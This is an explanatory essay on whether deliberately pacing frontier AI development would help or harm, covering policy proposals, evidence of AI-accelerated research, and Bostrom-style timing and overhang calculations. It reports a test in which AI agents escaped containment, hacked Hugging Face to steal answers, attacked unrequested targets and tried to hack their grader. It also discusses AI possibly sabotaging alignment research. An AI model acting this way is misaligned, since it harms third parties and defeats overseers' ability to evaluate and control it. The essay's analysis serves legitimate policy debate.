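# Could Deliberately Slowing AI Development Do More Harm Than Good?

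## What does it mean to pace AI development, and why is it being proposed?

Pacing AI development means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable AI systems, without necessarily stopping it. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of others. For years, the pressure to slow these companies came mostly from outside them. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to help create the means of slowing down. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should begin.

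### Pacing, pauses, bans and options

People on all sides use "slow", "pause" and "stop" loosely, and some of the quarrel comes from nothing more than that.

Pacing leaves development running. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, gives a typical version: developers keep selling and deploying AI, but run their research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on the compute they may spend on it. (Compute is the computing power that goes into training, testing and running AI models.)

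A pause is a complete but temporary stop to improving the most capable models. The best-known proposal for one is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no major developer did so.

An indefinite ban lasts until somebody lifts it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, distinguishes it from a slowdown in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Carroll wrote that the world may soon urgently want either a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some members of the US Congress want a narrower ban, covering only recursive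 self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds more capable AI systems, in a loop that may speed up.

A pacing option is the set of tools, institutions and agreements that would let a slowdown start quickly and run well. Having the option doesn't itself slow development, and it may never be used. The White House has taken steps toward one small part of it, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline wouldn't slow any training runs, but two governments trying to agree on a slowdown quickly would want one.

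### What a frontier developer spends its compute on

Many concrete proposals would affect how a developer divides its chips among training, experiments, and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, often over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Experiments are smaller runs that researchers use to test ideas before committing to a full training run. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or work on a piece of software.

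AI companies use chips for training and experiments, which improve the next model, and for customer inference, which brings in the revenue. A rule that moves chips from research to customers could therefore slow progress without idling data centres or taking services away from anyone. Parrack's cap works this way, and Hashim and colleagues mention that in early 2027 a US state might limit the percentage of compute going to research.

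Research and inference overlap when a developer sets its own model to write research code and launch experiments, because the chips are doing inference for the purpose of research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. A cap that counted only training runs would miss this activity, which is what worries the people asking for pacing.

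### How the proposal moved inside the companies

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively. Amodei compares studying their alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, only more recent models are worth studying. People who backed the 2023 letter may not accept this account, but it explains how someone can reject the old proposal and make a new one.

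Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change of mood through a series of company disclosures in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI followed on 21 July with a disclosure about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

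OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, escaped the closed test environment onto the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with its testing. Axios reports that Modal Labs was also a victim.

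Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal, but the agents' behaviour alarmed people. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, though Amodei adds that similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

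Some people changed their views, at least partly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast progress, called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had thought before the hack that forcing developers to slow down would be premature and that the tools for doing it were poor. Afterwards, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI in particular might have to halt and fix its misalignment problems. The incident also connected the worry that AI systems disregard instructions with the worry that companies will hand their research over to them, which people had often discussed separately. If a company hands its research to systems that disregard instructions, those systems will be building their own successors. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit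 Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to give that kind of control to a system that was not clearly aligned.

### The July statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

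They want the option to pace AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not propose a speed, a trigger for slowing, or a body to decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatures from the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134, 267 were anonymous. The count later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts the signatories at only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior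 people signed at a much higher rate.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the need to pace would come "at some point in the future", and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects several immediate objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that people who run a company can simply stop. Others suspected established firms of trying to shut out competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the same day that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", although his own chief scientist had signed. The signatories had already addressed Sinofsky's point in their text, which says that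 a company that stops alone loses ground while its competitors continue. That problem is real, but it also gives companies that would rather not stop an excuse to keep going.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, also criticized the statement, but from the opposite direction, calling it "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, someone would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz largely shares that view of the danger but defends the statement's vague wording because blunter wording would have drawn fewer signatures.

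### Amodei's three steps

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei goes further than the statement and calls for slowing AI development now. His reasons are the Hugging Face incident and drastically faster progress since roughly the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside examiners access close to an employee's, so that somebody independent can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
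- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". Pacing is meant to allow an extra year or two of work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

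Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that the man proposing to set the pace runs the leading company. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. China dismissed the call as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

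By November the argument had reached legislatures. Amodei outlined principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that some Anthropic employees were asking whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors carried on, a suggestion Amodei rejected.

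### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Much of the case for urgency rests on the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research. The evidence mostly supports this, but the size of the speedup is less clear, and nearly all the data belong to AI companies.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since a team can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as fast, and Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. In an August document, the company put the overall effect at less than a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a less certain estimate, with a central value just below two and one indicator implying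 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy treats a doubled rate of progress as "dramatic acceleration" if automated research is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

The closest outside look comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models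 About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

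OpenAI's account is more guarded. In September its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference software.

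Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the other way until late November. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. But on 29 November, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent gains in quality and its faster releases. The two statements can be partly reconciled. "End-to-end" covers the whole path from idea to finished model, and a lab can automate many steps while one slow step still limits the overall pace. Releasing four variants of a model in five weeks, as Google did, is also different from advancing the underlying capability faster. Some tension between the statements remains, and a company has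 different reasons for emphasis in a safety report and a newspaper interview.

A doubling at one company, with wide error bars, is enough to take the worry seriously, but it does not show that the acceleration will compound. If the acceleration did compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation would put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That would leave very little time to build a pacing option and even less to correct a bad one. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement with the warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The question is under what conditions an attempt to slow AI would leave the world worse off than the race would have without it, given that the race has dangers of its own.

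## What would the extra time be worth, and what would delay cost?

A slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from AI by more than the harm people suffer by waiting. That depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger and how fast people die, or suffer other disasters, in the meantime. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger, so careful people can make the same calculation and disagree by decades about how long to wait.

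### The basic argument

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the case for restraint in the tenth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem. He argues that making AI systems safe takes time, that at some stage developers may not have enough time to ensure that the systems they build next won't destroy humanity, and that restraint gives them more. Carlsmith thinks opponents often fail to engage with this argument. In his view, if they admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but rule one out anyway, they are accepting that humanity will die in the cases where it does need one.

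The first premise is hard to deny, although AI could change how much time the work takes. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and AI systems might do years of their work in months. Carlsmith hopes for this, but points out that AI systems doing this research would need time too. Other plans would take far longer. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky would use the time to make some humans more intelligent and leave alignment to them, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into software might be quicker with AI's help, but Carlsmith thinks it is still a long way off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. People who want to slow AI for the sake of safety may therefore want very different delays, from a year to a generation.

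Some evidence supports the second premise. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The Hugging Face hack is better evidence, because containment failed in practice. But neither shows that the next generation of models, or the one after, would be catastrophic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will reject the premise, and Carlsmith sets that objection aside. For everyone else, the premise depends on how likely catastrophe is. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the cases where people die for lack of restraint have to be weighed against the cases where restraint makes things worse.

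The third premise is the weakest. Slowing down gives researchers more time, but they can use it only if they have the compute and models they need and nobody else builds the dangerous system first. A company that slows down alone gains as much time as its lead over its competitors. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries controlling compute could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. Even a slowdown that everyone kept to would be of little use if safety research stalled too.

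### Does alignment research need new models?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that alignment research would stall during a pause. Researchers make progress on alignment by trying something, watching how the model behaves and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. Belrose also pointed out that the most successful alignment methods had made models more useful. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. If alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable", as Belrose put it, holding back capabilities would also hold back alignment.

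Belrose cites the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study then, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Belrose says this work contributed very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. A pause, Belrose argues, would bring back those conditions, and plausible but false speculation would become accepted because no experiment could refute it.

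I don't think the analogy holds up well.

Researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers during a pause would still have the existing ones. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, and one in late 2026 would leave them with agents that write research code, work in large groups and break into other companies' systems. The early theorists' failure is also weak evidence about pauses, since they would be expected to fail if the problem were very hard.

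Amodei agrees with Belrose that researchers need models worth studying, and he gives this as his reason for thinking a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use. But he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If he is right, researchers have a lot left to learn from these models before they need newer ones.

Events since 2023 support part of Belrose's case. New models do reveal new problems, and nobody could have learned how the Hugging Face swarm would behave by studying GPT-4. Events give less support to Belrose's optimism about the methods. Belrose argued that gradient descent, the standard training method, would almost surely remove secret plots, because plotting doesn't help a model score well. But hacking the grader, as the Hugging Face agents tried to do, can raise a score, so training that rewards high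 scores may strengthen that kind of misbehaviour.

Belrose's objection also applies much more to a long, complete halt than to pacing. Under pacing new models keep coming, and researchers get longer with each one. Belrose wanted each system to be only modestly more powerful than the last, so that well-tested AIs could help to align their successors, and a well-run slowdown would aim for the same thing. (Belrose expected a real one to end in a sudden jump instead, which is a separate problem.)

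### Why late time may be worth more

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks a month gained late in the process is worth more than a month gained early. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives two reasons. Moving too fast is more dangerous once AI is rapidly improving AI, and by then researchers have smarter AIs to help them with alignment and governance. The group sees this as a drawback of one of its own proposals, capping research at a constant share of compute, because the cap would gain most of its extra time while models were still relatively weak.

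The philosopher Nick Bostrom models a similar idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Before anyone has AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), safety researchers have to study its precursors and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He assumes that safety progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years after that, and then very slow. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often for developers to pause for a few months to a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely. In some versions of the model, it is even better to hurry towards AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

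The shape of that curve is a guess, and the benefit depends on being able to trust the AI doing the research. An AI capable enough to do alignment research may also be capable enough to sabotage it, or to align the next model to itself instead of to people. The useful period is after AI can do the research but before it can sabotage it, and nobody knows how long that period will be, or whether it will exist at all. If it is short, a plan to race ahead and stop just in time will work only if someone recognises within weeks that it is time to stop and has the power to act.

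### When to start

In August the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030.

They also saw reasons to begin before then. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or people may not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous ones. An early start also sets a precedent and gives institutions some practice. But slowing down early mostly lengthens the run-up to Automated Coder and does less to lengthen the dangerous period afterwards. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help.

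Some members of the group thought that starting aggressive pacing immediately, in August 2026, would be clearly good in expectation, while others thought it would be neutral or weakly good. They disagreed partly because they expected Automated Coder at different times. All of them wanted to start a moderate pilot immediately.

By December the group had published a firmer position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei still opposes a pause, but he too thinks the critical period has come, and wants to slow down during what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

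They differ more over how much time is needed. Amodei believes his extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and describes the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI as "nebulous". Both could be right, because the first year might remove a large part of the danger and still leave far more than anyone should accept. The year would then be well worth having, but not enough.

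### What waiting costs

Bostrom objects to a slowdown because people would die during the delay, whereas other opponents often cite lost profits or lost ground to China. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. The patient will die without the operation and has to decide whether to have it now or wait for a better surgeon.

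His calculations count only the interests of people alive today. In the simplest one, the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

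This figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and most supporters of pacing want neither.

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. Each year safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, and each year some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. The best time to wait is

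*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, *r* is about 0.69 and the best wait is about 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to a little over 3%.

The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations. These are some of them, with years of life discounted by 3% for each year they lie in the future:

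| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow and the risk is moderate, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. For anyone who puts the initial risk at 20% or more and expects reasonable progress, the best wait in the table is at least a year, which is about what Amodei asks for. The comparison is loose because Bostrom counts the wait from when someone could launch superintelligence,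 while Amodei wants to slow down before that.

### A break-even example

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why he and Bostrom differ. A quick check supports him. A rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The actual number is about 60 million, or 0.75%. Bostrom's figure spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years that the average person has left, but most deaths happen in old age. For a delay of a few years, the current death rate is the better guide.

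Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year. If it arrived a year later, 60 million more people would die. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A one-year delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 80 million).

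Whether a year of research could save more lives than the delay loses depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If the risk starts at 20% and the research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 2 points. That saves 160 million lives on average, while the delay loses 60 million. If the risk starts at 2% and the research again removes a tenth, the risk falls by only 0.2 points, which saves 16 million lives on average, and the delay does more harm than good.

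The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent all deaths, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5 points |
| AI would prevent all deaths, at the current death rate | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.375 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| Future generations dominate, and other disasters carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending civilisation | 0.1 points |
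| The same, with the yearly risk from other disasters at 1% | 1 point |

The threshold is also lower when AI is very dangerous, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the AI catastrophe anyway. At a starting risk of 50%, it falls from 0.75 points to about 0.38.

Superintelligence might prevent only some deaths, either because some causes of death are beyond even its abilities or because weaker AI prevents some deaths first. A slowdown leaves existing models in use, so medical research with them can continue, and the slowdown doesn't delay any cures found that way. Carlsmith is cautious about relying on this, because he expects people who give up the most capable systems to lose more of the benefits than advocates of narrower tools hope.

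If future generations count, extinction would be far worse than even 60 million deaths a year, because it would prevent everyone who might ever have lived. The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1% a year. If superintelligence would remove it entirely, a year's delay would need to cut AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points to offset it. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades. His biggest doubt is that the world might become more dangerous during the slowdown, for example if existing AI helped more people make biological weapons. The last row of the table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in that 0.1% risk.

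But taking the long view doesn't justify waiting for certainty. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would maintain restraint until there is something like a formal proof of safety. Once research removes less risk each year than the break-even amount, waiting longer adds to the total danger. This assumes a slowdown that starts and stops when it should and has no side effects. A slowdown that sent research to more careless developers could raise the risk of extinction, and then it wouldn't be justified however low the death rate was.

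Some critics reject Bostrom's way of counting altogether. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader, in a comment published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that life expectancy measures neither. The reader adds that in the surgery analogy, a planner decides on the operation without asking the patient. Carlsmith observes that if Bostrom were right about people's interests, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Hardly anyone is, and they are not obviously mistaken.

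Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also points out that people differ in how long they can safely wait. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch at little risk, but many people who are old or seriously ill can't, and they have the most to gain from an early one. Amodei, who is asking for the slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

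## Could progress jump when a slowdown ends?

A rule that stops developers from training larger models may not stop the supply of chips and new methods. If the rule later lapses, developers can use everything that has built up in the meantime, and AI might advance as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in years. Researchers call the unused stock an overhang, and Belrose expected a pause to end in a sudden jump because of it.

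### What builds up during a slowdown

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the 2023 debate about pausing AI, gives the usual version of the argument. AI improves partly because people find better methods and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A ban on large training runs would slow the work on methods slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to test them on, but it wouldn't slow chips at all. When the ban ended, every company would rush to train on the chips that had arrived in the meantime. Researchers might then first meet problems in a model far more capable than any they had studied, when without a ban they could have found and fixed those problems in a series of slightly better models.

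Belrose estimated how much better hardware could add to a jump. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, quotes the estimate in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* The computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much at the end. This figure leaves out the growing number of chips companies buy, which now matters more.

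Methods build up too, and they are easy to store. If a rule bars companies from using a new technique in large training runs, they can still work out the details in small ones and apply it at scale the day the rule ends. The AI Futures Project expects human engineers to keep making inference more efficient even during a complete pause.

Developers can also stockpile training data. A company that expects a pause could have its models generate data in advance. During the pause, it could sell an outside firm access to its model, and the firm would use the model to produce and grade data, then return the results. Formally, this would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on records of customers' use.

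Carlsmith also worries that an overhang could harm the rest of society if it hasn't adapted to the progress that built up while the rule was in force. The Hugging Face hack did little damage and taught people a lot. If a pause had skipped that generation of models, the first hack of this kind might have come from much stronger agents. But a pause also gives people longer to get used to the models they already have, so the practice they lose is with the models in between.

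### How large could the jump be?

Suppose the stock of usable chips grows by a factor *g* each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *a*. After a pause of *T* years, developers have room for a jump of

(*g* × *a*)^*T*

in effective compute, which is the amount of computing power they would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, based on the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two similar estimates, Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year and Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed for a fixed result halves roughly every eight months.

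With *g* = 2.6 and *a* = 3, a one-year pause makes a 7.8-fold jump possible. The table compares this with other cases. "Half pace" means that progress that used to take one year takes two.

| What happens during the slowdown | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause, with chips and algorithms improving as now | 7.8 | 61 | 475 |
| Full pause, with chip sales frozen at today's rate | 5.9 | 26 | 104 |
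| Full pause, with no new chips | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Full pause, with algorithms improving at half pace | 4.5 | 20 | 91 |
| Full pause, with no new chips and algorithms at half pace | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| No pause, but a limit that lets effective compute grow at half pace | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |

If governments froze chip sales at today's rate, factories would still add nearly as many chips in a year as now exist. To keep the hardware overhang from growing, governments would have to stop new chips from going into service altogether. Even then, better algorithms alone would leave room for a 27-fold jump after three years.

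The result depends heavily on *a*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least compute used to train a model to a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. With those figures, a one-year pause leaves room for a 42-fold to 156-fold jump. However, the figures are for repeating what others have already done, and improvements at the frontier may come more slowly.

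Regulators could also lift a pause in stages. Chips and methods would keep improving in the meantime, so the steps would have to cover the growth missed during the pause plus the growth during the lifting. After a two-year pause, raising the limit every quarter for one year would mean a 4.7-fold increase each time. Over two years each step would be 2.8-fold, and over four years 2.2-fold, compared with ordinary growth of about 1.7-fold a quarter. These steps are all much smaller than a 61-fold jump on a single day, but regulators would have to keep enforcing the limit until the last one. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and the pressure to drop the whole rule at once would grow.

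### Would developers really use it all at once?

The formula gives the room for a jump, and several things could keep the actual jump smaller.

Epoch AI finds that the top frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so most chips could still be used legally under a rule that covered only frontier training. Investment in AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year, would probably still fall somewhat, though how far is a guess. Companies spend some of that money because they expect better models, and moving chips from research to serving customers would lower the price of inference.

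Developers would also need to move chips from serving customers back to research. This is technically easier than it used to be, because much of modern training involves having a model attempt tasks many times and grading the attempts, which is much the same work as serving customers. The commercial obstacle is larger, since every chip moved back to research stops earning money. If a developer used half its chips for research before a one-year pause but could use only a fifth of them for research afterwards, its room for a jump would shrink from 7.8-fold to about 3-fold.

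Even a full jump may sound worse than it is. In the simplest case, a two-year pause followed by a 61-fold jump leaves developers with the same effective compute they would have had on that date without a pause. People lose the chance to study the models in between, but they gain two years to study the existing ones, and Amodei thinks there is still a lot to learn from those. A new training run also takes weeks or months, and a careful developer could make several smaller jumps, though one racing its competitors might not.

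This comparison fails if AI systems are doing the research. More chips then mean more artificial researchers and more experiments, so the stored compute speeds up all later research. Progress after the pause could be faster than it would ever have been without one.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that progress could jump after a pause if compute kept growing during it. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then using the time to build with dry wood. He uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, about five times as fast. If governments halted algorithmic progress in 2030 and compute then grew 100-fold by 2033, an explosion starting in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as one starting in 2030. One starting in 2040 would be about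 600 times as fast, so what would have taken a year could take a day.

Davidson assumes that compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, roughly twice the current rate estimated by Epoch AI. At 2.6-fold a year, compute would grow about 18-fold during a three-year pause, and the explosion would be about 7 times as fast. A one-year pause would make it about twice as fast. That is still a real loss, because an explosion that would have lasted a year would end in about six months, removing half a year from the period that the AI Futures Project considers most valuable.

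The estimate of a fivefold speedup is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. If so, a large overhang would speed up research much less than Davidson fears.

How much an overhang matters depends on what would have happened without a pause. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10%, a long pause that let chips pile up could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed. People who think AI is only moderately dangerous therefore have the most reason to worry about an overhang.

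### Deciding when to lift the limit

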